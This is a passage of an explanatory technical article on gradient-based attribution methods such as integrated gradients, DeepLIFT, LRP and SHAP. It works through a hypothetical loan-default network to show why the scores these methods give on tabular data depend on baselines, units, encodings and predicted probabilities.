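# Limits of gradient-based attribution for tabular data and rarely predicted classes

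## What gradient attribution computes

Gradient-based attribution methods explain the output of a neural network. Each method takes a trained network, one input and one of the network's outputs, and gives every input feature a score, called its attribution, for its part in that output. The methods compute these scores from derivatives of the output with respect to the features, or from finite differences that serve a similar purpose. Most of the methods date from 2013 to 2017, when researchers wanted to see which pixels of a photograph led an image classifier to its label. Few of the formulas require pixels, and people also use them on tabular data, which consists of rows of named features with different units and types, such as income, age and occupation.

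### A network with three features and three outcomes

A hypothetical lender has records of 10,000 past loans. Borrowers repaid 9,000 of them on time, paid late on 850, and defaulted on 150. The lender trains a network to predict the outcome from monthly income in thousands of euros, age in years, and occupation, coded as 1 for the self-employed and 0 for employees.

The network first computes one raw score per outcome, the logit. In the smallest possible network, with a single layer, each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, the bias. With invented weights:

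$$z_{\text{on time}} = -1 + 0.8\,\text{income} + 0.03\,\text{age} - 0.4\,\text{self-employed}$$

$$z_{\text{late}} = 0.5 - 0.1\,\text{income} - 0.01\,\text{age} + 0.2\,\text{self-employed}$$

$$z_{\text{default}} = 3 - 1.2\,\text{income} - 0.05\,\text{age} + 0.8\,\text{self-employed}$$

Ana is 40, self-employed, and earns 3,000 euros a month. Her logits are 2.2, 0.0 and −1.8. The softmax function turns the logits of all classes into probabilities that sum to one:

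$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

For Ana it gives 0.886 for repayment on time, 0.098 for late payment and 0.016 for default.

The partial derivative of an output $f$ with respect to a feature $x_i$, written $\partial f/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which $f$ changes when $x_i$ changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay fixed. For the default logit and income it is −1.2, so another thousand euros a month lowers the logit by 1.2. In a single-layer network this rate is the same for every applicant. Larger networks have hidden layers between the features and the logits, usually built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The rates then differ between applicants and can be exactly zero. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the rates for all features in one backward pass.

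The output being explained can be a logit or a probability. The technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses one symbol for either, and $f$ stands for either in the formulas below.

### Plain gradient and SmoothGrad

The plain gradient uses the derivative itself as the score:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) defined an "explanation vector" as the local gradient of a class probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the idea to deep image classifiers, using the class score instead of the probability. They started from a linear model, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. Near any given image, a linear function (the first-order Taylor expansion) approximates the nonlinear network,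 and its weights are the partial derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The class score is most sensitive to small changes in the pixels with the largest derivatives.

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, but not how much of the present output the feature accounts for. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, show this difference on simulated tabular data. They generated an outcome as $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, trained a ReLU network on 2,000 rows, and computed attributions for 1,000 more. The plain gradient was close to 1 for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$ throughout, whether the feature's value was large, small or negative.

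Plain gradients can also jump about. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image by an amount too small for a person to see and found that the partial derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly on the way. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input many times and average the gradients:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_j)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

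The SmoothGrad score is the average sensitivity in a neighbourhood of the input, and the noise level $\sigma$ sets its width. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that, on photographs, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked well, with little visible change after about 50 samples. These findings rest on visual inspection, since there was no ground truth to compare with.

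### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Multiplying the derivative by the feature's value turns a rate into an amount:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. In a linear model the estimate is exact, and $w_i x_i$ is what most people would call the feature's contribution. But a feature whose value is zero always scores zero. In an example from Smilkov and colleagues, the pixels of a black ball on a white background always score zero if black is encoded as 0. Likewise, occupation always scores zero for an employee in the lender's table, because employees are coded as 0.

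A derivative at one point can also miss an effect that has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the one-feature network $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If $x$ is income in thousands, the output at an income of 2,000 ($x = 2$) is 1, all of it due to income, but the plain gradient and gradient times input are both zero.

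Their solution, integrated gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input against which to measure each contribution. The method follows the straight line from baseline to input, averages the gradient along it, and multiplies by the distance the feature has travelled:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the flat example, with a baseline of zero income, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance from the baseline is 2, so income receives an attribution of 1. In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

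### Completeness, and one applicant scored four ways

Integrated gradients have a property that the plain gradient lacks. Completeness means that the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a sanity check, most useful when the score itself is used as a number, such as in a model that estimates insurance premiums from people's credit features. It also tests the numerical integration. If the attributions don't add up to the right total, the integral needs more points.

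The lender's default logit is linear, so Ana's attributions are easy to work out by hand. The table uses two baselines for integrated gradients, an input of all zeros and the average applicant. The average applicant has an income of 2,500 euros, an age of 45 and an occupation value of 0.2, because one borrower in five is self-employed.

| Feature and Ana's value | Plain gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Integrated gradients, average baseline |
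|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income: 3 | −1.2 | −3.6 | −3.6 | −0.60 |
| Age: 40 | −0.05 | −2.0 | −2.0 | +0.25 |
| Self-employed: 1 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.64 |
| Sum | −0.45 | −4.8 | −4.8 | +0.29 |

The plain gradient is the list of weights, and its sum has no useful meaning. Gradient times input sums to −4.8, which is Ana's logit of −1.8 minus the 3 that the network would output for an applicant whose features are all zero. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline give exactly the same attributions, as they must for a linear function. With the average applicant as the baseline, they sum to 0.29, the amount by which Ana's default logit exceeds that applicant's −2.09.

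The rankings differ too. By absolute size, age comes last under the plain gradient and second under gradient times input. When the baseline is the average applicant instead of zero, occupation overtakes income. The sign for age also flips, because 40 is above zero but below the average age. All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees "age: −2.0" cannot interpret it without knowing the baseline. The baseline also mattered in Koenen and Wright's trained network, where the scores for a feature with a mean of 2 shifted towards zero when they moved the baseline from zero to the feature averages.

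Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. An analyst could assign all of Ana's −4.8 to age and still satisfy it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) constructs a rule whose attributions add up to the correct total but all have the same sign as the prediction, so no feature can count against the outcome.

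For that reason Sundararajan and colleagues added further requirements. A feature that the function ignores should score zero, and two features with interchangeable roles and equal values should score the same. They argued that only integrated gradients satisfies such conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under other sets of axioms. These results don't help with choosing the baseline, which they take as given.

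### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

Two methods pass scores backwards through the network one layer at a time, with rules of their own in place of the ordinary derivative.

DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on both and record how far each internal unit moved. Where backpropagation would use the slope of a unit, DeepLIFT uses a multiplier, the contribution divided by the change in the unit's input. For a ReLU under the simpler of their two rules, Rescale, this is

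$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x} = \frac{y(x) - y(x')}{x - x'}$$

The multiplier $m_i$ for a feature is found by multiplying the multipliers along each route from the feature to the output, then adding the products. The attribution is $a_i = m_i\,(x_i - x_i')$. In the flat income example, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 while its output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is 0.5, and income again receives an attribution of 1. DeepLIFT satisfies completeness, under the name "summation-to-delta", and needs one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients need dozens.

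Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output itself as an amount of "relevance" and shares it out. Each unit $k$ in a layer hands its relevance $R_k$ down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, not an attribution as elsewhere, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight between units $i$ and $k$. The scores in each layer have the same total, so the feature scores add up to the output. Bach and colleagues define LRP by this conservation requirement, which various formulas can meet. The scores depend on how the formula treats the bias. If the denominator includes the bias, Ana's scores are −3.6, −2.0 and +0.8, the same as gradient times input, and the remaining 3 goes to the bias. If the denominator includes only the features, her scores are −1.35,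 −0.75 and +0.3, which add up to her logit of −1.8. Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016 that LRP matches gradient times input for any network with piecewise linear units, as long as the bias terms stay in the denominators.

Replacing derivatives with rules can make feature scores depend on how a network is wired, not only on the function it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that compute the same output for every input but are wired differently, and DeepLIFT and LRP scored the features differently on each. Methods that use only true gradients of the function give both networks the same scores.

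### Many baselines: expected gradients, Shapley values and SHAP

Expected gradients avoid the need to pick a single baseline. The method draws many baselines from a distribution $D$, often the training rows, and averages the integrated gradients:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\left[(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha\right]$$

A common shortcut is to draw one random point on the line between each baseline and the input, so each sample needs only one gradient. The attributions sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines, and each one measures how far a feature moves the output away from that average. With the lender's own borrowers as baselines, Ana's attributions equal her scores against the average applicant because the logit is linear. In a model with hidden layers, the two would generally differ.

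The usual standard for such scores is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. To calculate it, one starts from a reference applicant, switches the features to Ana's values one at a time, and records how much the output moves at each switch. These movements depend on the order of the switches, so a feature's Shapley value is its average movement over all orders. Three features have only six orders, but ten thousand pixels have so many that software has to approximate the average. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies this idea to the predictions of machine-learning models. Its general form needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any kind of model. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that DeepSHAP, a version for networks, approximates Shapley values by averaging DeepLIFT scores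 over many baselines.

In a linear model, the Shapley value measured against the average prediction is $w_i x_i - w_i\,\mathbb{E}[X_i]$, the same as expected gradients. The two methods differ when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients attribute the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value, and so sets the output, all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature one half, because the output stays at zero until both features have changed. DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, also splits the output evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective, so a disagreement with SHAP is not by itself evidence against a gradient method.

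### Grad-CAM and the image origins

Grad-CAM, a method from 2016, works only on convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and produce a stack of maps that show where each filter responded. If $A_k$ is the $k$-th map in the last convolutional layer, the method averages the derivative of the class output over all positions in that map and uses the result as a weight:

$$\omega_k = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_k}\right), \qquad \text{map} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \omega_k A_k\Big)$$

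The result is a coarse map of the regions that support class $c$. The lender's network has no such layer, so this map cannot be computed for Ana.

The other methods do run on her data, but the papers that established them had other uses in mind.

| Method | Date of the paper | Data in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient on deep networks | December 2013 | ImageNet photographs |
| LRP | July 2015 | Photographs, handwritten digits, images of geometric shapes |
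| Gradient times input | May 2016 | Small photographs, DNA sequences |
| Integrated gradients | March 2017 | Photographs, retinal scans, text, molecules |
| DeepLIFT | April 2017 | Handwritten digits, simulated DNA |
| SmoothGrad | June 2017 | Photographs, handwritten digits |

None of these demonstrations involved a table with columns in different units. Later work applied the methods to other measurements. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, for instance, uses LRP on data about how people walk. Koenen and Wright describe their simulations, published in 2024, as the first independent comparison of these methods on tabular data to examine how the attributions correlate with known effects.

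### Two difficulties, and two meanings of "rare"

For tabular data, the scores depend on how the data is recorded. If the lender records income in euros instead of thousands of euros, its weight becomes −0.0012 and income drops from first to last in the plain gradient ranking, although every prediction stays the same. The codes for categories and the choice of baseline also affect the scores.

The other limit concerns outcomes that the network considers unlikely. The derivative of a softmax probability contains that probability as a factor, so it shrinks towards zero as the probability does. For Ana, the derivative of the default logit with respect to income is −1.2, but the derivative of the default probability is only −0.03. A lender who wants to know what keeps Ana's risk of default low may get numbers too small to tell apart.

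This is a problem of low-probability classes, which are different from rare ones. A class is rare if it has few training examples, and low-probability if the network gives it little probability on the input at hand. Default is rare in the lender's records, with 150 cases in 10,000, and it is also improbable for Ana. Ben is 22, self-employed, and earns 1,000 euros a month. The network puts his probability of default at 0.64, and the derivative with respect to income is −0.34, more than ten times Ana's, although the weights and the 150 training cases are the same. Carl is 20 and self-employed with no income. For him the improbable outcome is repayment on time, at 0.024, although it is by far the most common outcome in the data.

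Low predicted probabilities and scarce training examples call for different remedies. The softmax alone can make the scores for an improbable outcome small, and attributing the logit instead of the probability may restore them. If the training data contain few defaults, the network can learn the wrong patterns for default, and the attributions may then be large, clear and faithful to a flawed model.

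## What image methods assume that a table does not provide

Except for Grad-CAM, the attribution methods run on Ana's loan application as easily as on a photograph. But researchers developed them on images, where they could rely on several things that the lender's table lacks.

| What the image setting provides | Methods that rely on it | The lender's table |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs in one unit | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | Thousands of euros, years, and a code of 0 or 1 |
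| Neighbouring inputs that form a region | Grad-CAM, and any method whose scores people read as a heatmap | Columns in arbitrary order |
| Convolutional feature maps | Grad-CAM | Ordinary hidden layers |
| A viewer who can compare the scores with the picture | No formula, but much of the early evidence, including SmoothGrad's | No picture |

### Units, regions, feature maps and viewers

A pixel value measures brightness, so a change of 0.1 means the same thing anywhere in a photograph. The columns of an image dataset all hold the same signal from different sensors, as Beyazit, Kozaczuk and colleagues (2023) note in *An Inductive Bias for Tabular Deep Learning*, but the columns of a typical table hold different kinds of quantities. The plain gradient is a rate per unit, so ranking income against age means comparing an effect per thousand euros with an effect per year. SmoothGrad also needs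 a common unit for the noise it adds. A noise level of 0.5 in every column would typically move income by 500 euros and age by six months, and would give Ana occupation codes such as 0.6, which no borrower has. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP all multiply a slope or weight by an amount in the feature's own unit, so the unit cancels.

Neighboring pixels usually have similar brightness, as *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) points out, and an object covers many of them, so a viewer can treat a patch of high scores as a single finding, such as "the ear". Most of the formulas ignore which inputs are neighbors. If the lender swapped the age and income columns along with their weights, the two scores would swap places and nothing else would change. People assume that neighboring inputs belong together when they read the scores as a picture.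 Grad-CAM builds this assumption into its computation because it scores regions.

Grad-CAM can show which parts of an image influenced a prediction because a convolutional filter applies the same few weights at every position, so each position in its output corresponds to a region of the image. In an ordinary hidden layer, each unit combines features such as income, age and occupation into one number, which doesn't correspond to any location in the input. Anyone moving from medical scans to patient records is likely to miss having Grad-CAM. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (Sierra-Botero, Molina-Taborda and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was the most common explanation method in a non-exhaustive set of MRI studies since 2017, at 34 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for SHAP.

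The last item in the table is whether a person can check the attribution by looking at it. If a network labels a photograph "dog" and the heatmap highlights the grass, the viewer can see that something is wrong with the network or the method. If occupation outranks income in Ana's scores, there is no similar visual check. A loan officer could say whether the ranking fits her experience of borrowers, but the network may have learned something else. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, calls such plausibility checks circular and has the same objection to trusting scores because several methods agree on them. The objection also applies to photographs, since a heatmap centred on the dog doesn't prove that the network uses the dog, but a gross failure is at least visible there. Some explanation tasks are nevertheless easier on tables than on images.

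### Noise in one pixel and noise in one feature

Noisy gradients can put irrelevant features into an attribution map, and Sierra-Botero and colleagues describe this as a weakness of gradient methods in general. On a photograph, the noise produces a speckled heatmap, which viewers can still read because they automatically average over patches.

Suppose every pixel in a patch of 100 has a true score of 1, and each computed score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging $n$ independent errors divides their standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so the error in the patch's average score has a standard deviation of 0.1. Errors in neighbouring pixels are probably correlated, which makes the gain smaller, but the average is still more reliable than any single pixel's score. Suppose Ana's age also has a true score of 1 and the same random error. Age has no neighbours to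 average over, so its computed score has the wrong sign about one time in six.

That matters because people act on the score of a single feature, which they rarely do with a single pixel. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2022) observe in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* that the columns of a table typically carry meaning individually, and give age and weight as examples. The lender may rely on a single score to tell Ana that her age counted against her, or that a higher income would help.

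Irrelevant features can also receive much of the attribution. On Katakam's synthetic tables, where 14 or 15 of the 20 features had no effect on the label, integrated gradients assigned those features between a quarter and just over half of all attribution. Some of this attribution may be faithful, because a network can learn to use irrelevant columns. Grinsztajn and colleagues found that adding random columns hurt plain networks more than it hurt tree-based models.

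### A threshold in age

Suppose that the output depends on age through a threshold at 25:

$$f(\text{age}) = \text{sigmoid}\big(10(\text{age} - 25)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\text{age} - 25)}}$$

The function is almost 0 for a 20-year-old and almost 1 for a 27-year-old, and nearly all of the rise happens within half a year of the threshold. Its derivative, $10 f (1 - f)$, is 2.5 per year at 25 but about 0.00000002 at 27.

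The plain gradient therefore gives age almost no importance for the 27-year-old, and multiplying by 27 doesn't help. This is correct for small changes, since being a month older or younger wouldn't change the output, but it is badly wrong as a measure of whether age matters to her result. SmoothGrad does a little better, giving an average slope of about 0.06 with noise of one year. However, typically only one or two of 50 draws land close enough to 25 to contribute much, so the estimate varies a lot from run to run.

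Integrated gradients with a baseline of 20 recover the change. The average slope between 20 and 27 is 1/7, and multiplying it by the seven years travelled gives 1. The calculation needs enough points, however, because the slope is so narrow. Taking the gradient at the right-hand end of each interval gives these attributions for age:

| Number of points | Attribution |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.40 |
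| 20 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 1.00 |

The first two fail the completeness check, because the total should be almost exactly 1. The baseline also has to lie on the other side of the threshold from the input. With a baseline of 30, the attribution is again almost zero. Even the correct attribution of 1 does not show where the threshold is, so the 27-year-old cannot tell from it that the model's output would be the same at age 26 but different at 24.

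Image classifiers also have flat stretches, but a photograph's label seldom depends on whether one particular pixel passes a certain brightness. In a table, a single column's value can decide the outcome by crossing a threshold, as it does in many real rules, including age limits and minimum incomes.

### Are tabular targets more irregular?

How often such thresholds matter depends on the target, which is the true relation between the features and the outcome. A target is irregular if the outcome changes abruptly over short distances in the features. The regularity of a target is a different property from the smoothness of a photograph, in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* only conjectures a link between the two.

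Grinsztajn and colleagues tested for irregularity indirectly. They took tabular classification datasets, kept the five most important features of each, and blurred the training labels by averaging them over nearby rows. They then trained models on the blurred labels and measured accuracy on test data. A little blurring markedly reduced the accuracy of tree-based models, which split features at cut-off values and can fit sudden changes, but barely affected neural networks. This suggests that the labels contained fine detail that the trees had used and the networks had not learned. In one example, with two features from a dataset on electricity, a random forest reached 85 per cent accuracy and a plain network 80 per cent. The forest had fit irregular patterns in the date that the network smoothed over.

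That experiment contains no images, but Beyazit and colleagues compared 14 tabular datasets with five image datasets. They treated the labels as a signal along the direction in which the data vary most, and used a Fourier transform to measure how much of that signal was high-frequency, or rapidly fluctuating. With every feature scaled from 0 to 1, the image datasets had significantly less high-frequency content than the tabular ones.

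The tables in this comparison were more irregular, but part of the irregularity came from how the numbers were scaled. When Beyazit and colleagues divided each feature by its standard deviation instead of scaling it to the range from 0 to 1, their measure of irregularity fell on all eight tabular datasets for which they list it, in one case from 16.24 to 0.35. With 0-to-1 scaling, a few extreme values can push the other rows close together, which may explain some of the original gap. They present the comparison as motivation for their method and leave the causes to later work.

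More recent work supports the claim that abrupt changes make tables harder for networks. In *Tabular Numeric Stretch Transformation*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) rescale features before training, widening the parts of a feature's range where the target changes quickly and narrowing the rest. On 38 datasets, this beat every other transformation they tried, with the largest gains in regression. Neural networks can still do well on tabular data, however. In *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023) compared 19 algorithms on 176 datasets. TabPFN, a neural network, did best on average, even though it could effectively use only 3,000 training rows.

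None of these experiments measured attributions, so we can only infer what they imply for explanations. A network that smooths over the threshold at 25 may have a sizeable gradient at 27, which describes the network accurately but is misleading about the data. If the network fits the threshold well, its gradient at 27 is close to zero, and the plain gradient hides the effect of age. Stretching the feature makes the threshold easier to learn but doesn't change this. The derivative per year of age is the network's slope multiplied by the slope of the stretch, and for the same function of age, this product is the same at 27 as it was without stretching.

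### Turning a table into an image

Some researchers draw each row of a table as an image and train a convolutional network on the images, which provides the feature maps that Grad-CAM needs.

*LM-IGTD* (Gómez-Martínez, Lara-Abelenda and colleagues, 2024) gives each feature one pixel, whose brightness represents the feature's value. To arrange the pixels, the algorithm ranks all pairs of features by dissimilarity and all pairs of pixels by distance. It then swaps pixels to match the two rankings as closely as it can, so that similar features end up side by side. A table with a dozen columns makes a tiny image, so the method enlarges it with noisy copies of the features, most of which have a correlation of 0.90 to 0.99 with the original. The convolutional network beat all four conventional models on five of 12 small datasets, but those models did not include boosted trees or random forests.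 Grad-CAM's heatmap for a hepatitis dataset highlighted the pixels for steroid use, bilirubin and protime, a measure of blood clotting.

Chushig-Muzo, López-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *VG-TIE*, use a richer picture of 64 by 64 pixels. A principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in which features vary together, supplies the coordinates of each feature. If two features land on the same pixel, the method shifts them by one pixel. Each feature appears as a circle that grows larger and brighter the further its value lies from the average, green if it is above and red if it is below. Blue lines connect certain pairs of features according to their values. To score a feature, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues multiply the Grad-CAM heat at its position by the brightness of the picture there:

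$$\phi_j = \text{heat}(r_j, c_j) \times \text{brightness}(r_j, c_j)$$

In the breast cancer dataset, the heatmaps for malignant samples cover the lower left of the image, where the tumour size measurements are, and perimeter, area and radius score highest. In a diabetes dataset, glucose ranks first overall, as it does under two tree-based models.

These results are medically plausible, but the way the pictures are built could explain part of them. Grad-CAM computes its heat on the last convolutional maps, which are usually much smaller than the image, then enlarges the result. The network in *VG-TIE* has three convolutional blocks. If each one halves the width, as is common, the last maps measure 8 by 8, and each cell covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. Features that vary together, such as radius, perimeter and area, can fall into the same patch and receive nearly the same heat. The differences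 between their scores then come mainly from the brightness, which depends on the patient's values and not on how the network uses them.

The brightness factor also gives a score of zero to any feature at its average, because that feature is drawn in black. This happens however much the network relies on the feature, unless a line or a neighbouring circle crosses its position. Gradient times input likewise gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero. Grad-CAM's final ReLU also discards negative evidence, so the scores cannot show that a low glucose level counted against a diagnosis of diabetes.

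The noisy copies in *LM-IGTD* introduce their own bias. One variant makes more copies of the features that a separate selection procedure ranked as relevant, and this variant performed best on both datasets for which Gómez-Martínez and colleagues show heatmaps. Since the copies cluster around the original, a feature with more copies occupies a larger area and is more likely to overlap a hot region. Its prominence in the heatmap may therefore partly reflect a ranking made before the network was trained.

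The way a table is encoded as an image affects the network itself. Chushig-Muzo and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network on different encodings of the same tables. On the breast cancer data, the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, ranged from 0.49 to 0.99 across encodings. The encodings differ in more than the position of the features, so the range doesn't isolate the effect of layout, but it does mean that Grad-CAM would be explaining very different networks.

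Neither paper tests whether changing the layout changes the scores. A simple test is to shuffle the positions of the features, retrain the network, and compare the scores for the same rows. Retraining alone also changes scores, so the comparison needs several networks trained on the original layout. If blood pressure gains importance whenever it is placed next to glucose, the layout is responsible. Where each feature has its own pixel, an analyst can also replace Grad-CAM with integrated gradients on the pixel values, adding up the scores if a feature is copied to several pixels. This gives each feature a separate, signed score, but the network still depends on the layout.

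## Scaling the numbers and encoding the categories

If the lender leaves its data as a table, every feature keeps its own score, but the score can still depend on how the lender records the data. The lender chooses the unit of income, whether to count age from birth or from 18, and whether occupation takes up one column or four.

### A rate depends on its unit

Suppose a card company predicts how much revenue a customer will bring, using yearly income in euros and the number of late payments in the past year:

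$$\text{score} = 0.00005\,\text{income} + 0.8\,\text{late payments}$$

The plain gradient is 0.00005 for income and 0.8 for late payments, so late payments rank 16,000 times higher. This compares the effect of one more euro of annual income with that of one more late payment, even though one euro is a much smaller change. If the company records income in thousands of euros, the gradient for income becomes 0.05 and the ratio drops to 16.

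A common remedy is to multiply each derivative by its column's standard deviation, so that the comparison reflects typical differences between customers. If the standard deviation is 20,000 euros for income and 0.5 for late payments, the results are 1.0 for income and 0.4 for late payments, so income now ranks higher. A network trained on z-scores (each value minus its column's mean, divided by the column's standard deviation) already has derivatives in this form.

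The standard deviation depends on who the customers are, though. In a branch where incomes vary by only 5,000 euros, income would score 0.25 and rank lower again. Multiplying by the standard deviation also shrinks the scores of yes/no features that are rarely yes. A 0/1 column that equals 1 in a share $p$ of the rows has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 0.1 when $p$ is 1 per cent. A weight of 2 on that column shrinks to 0.2, although the full 2 applies to every customer in that 1 per cent. Analysts can instead score each feature over a step that readers understand, such as 1,000 euros a year or one late payment, and print the steps next to the scores.

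Attribution methods can rank features differently even when the features share a unit. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, predict a person's capital in ten years as $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where both investments are in dollars. The plain gradient ranks $x_2$ far above $x_1$. But if the person has put 100,000 dollars into $x_1$ and 1,000 into $x_2$, gradient times input gives 105,000 for $x_1$ and 10,000 for $x_2$. The gradient shows which investment would return more for an extra dollar, and the product shows how much each investment contributes to the predicted capital. The choice of method therefore depends on which of these the reader wants to know.

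### Which scores survive a conversion

Suppose the lender replaces a column $x$ with $u = cx + d$ and adjusts the network so that every output stays the same. The derivative with respect to $u$ is the old derivative divided by $c$. A method that multiplies the derivative by the distance from a baseline brings the $c$ back:

$$(u - u')\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial u} = c\,(x - x') \cdot \frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = (x - x')\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

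The constant $d$ cancels out of the difference, as long as the lender also converts the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this property affine scale invariance and give the example of a temperature, which should get the same attribution in Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves it for a family of methods that includes the Aumann-Shapley method, from which integrated gradients derive. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) specifies that the input and the baseline must each represent the same absolute temperature as before, and that the model must be adjusted to the new scale.

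Gradient times input meets only half of this condition. Changing the unit doesn't affect the score, but moving the zero point does, because the method always measures from zero. Ana's age scores −0.05 × 40 = −2.0 for the default logit. If the lender records years over 18 instead and lowers the bias from 3 to 2.1 to compensate, every applicant keeps the same logit, but Ana's age scores −0.05 × 22 = −1.1. With years over 40, it would score 0.

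Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed the problem on handwritten digits in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that values ranged from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, and changed the first-layer biases to compensate. The original and adjusted networks had identical weights and made identical predictions. The plain gradient gave the same heatmaps for both, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different ones. Integrated gradients gave the same heatmaps when the baseline was an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, because that value shifted with the data.

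This baseline failed too when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard, because one value for the whole image cannot match a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. In a table, this problem is easy to avoid because a baseline computed column by column, such as the average applicant, changes with any shift. Kindermans and colleagues also chose a shift to make a drawing of a cat appear in an attribution. Similarly, whoever chooses the zero point for age can choose Ana's age score under gradient times input.

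| Method | Euros to thousands of euros | Age to years over 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | Scores change | Same scores |
| Gradient times input | Same scores | Scores change |
| Integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, baseline fixed at zero | Same scores | Scores change |
| Integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, baseline converted with the data | Same scores | Same scores |

### Retraining, logarithms and bins

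The table holds for one function expressed in different units. In practice, people usually rescale the data before training, and a blog post from the Netherlands eScience Center notes that different preprocessing produces a different model with different predictions. A network trained on raw euros starts from the same kind of random weights as one trained on z-scores, but its inputs are thousands of times larger, so training proceeds differently. The attributions may differ even under a method that is invariant to units. To separate the two effects, an analyst can convert a trained network by hand, as Kindermans and colleagues did, and compare it with a retrained one.

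If a transformation is nonlinear, no adjustment of the baseline restores the scores. Suppose an output equals savings, in thousands of euros, times the number of borrowers on the loan. The baseline has savings of 1 and one borrower, the input has savings of 100 and two borrowers, and the output rises from 1 to 200. Integrated gradients attribute 148.5 to savings and 50.5 to the number of borrowers. If the lender instead records the base-10 logarithm of savings, and the network undoes the logarithm so that all outputs stay the same, the attributions become 177.5 and 21.5. Both pairs add up to 199, but they differ because a straight path from baseline to input on the logarithmic scale is curved on the original scale, so the method averages the gradients over different points.

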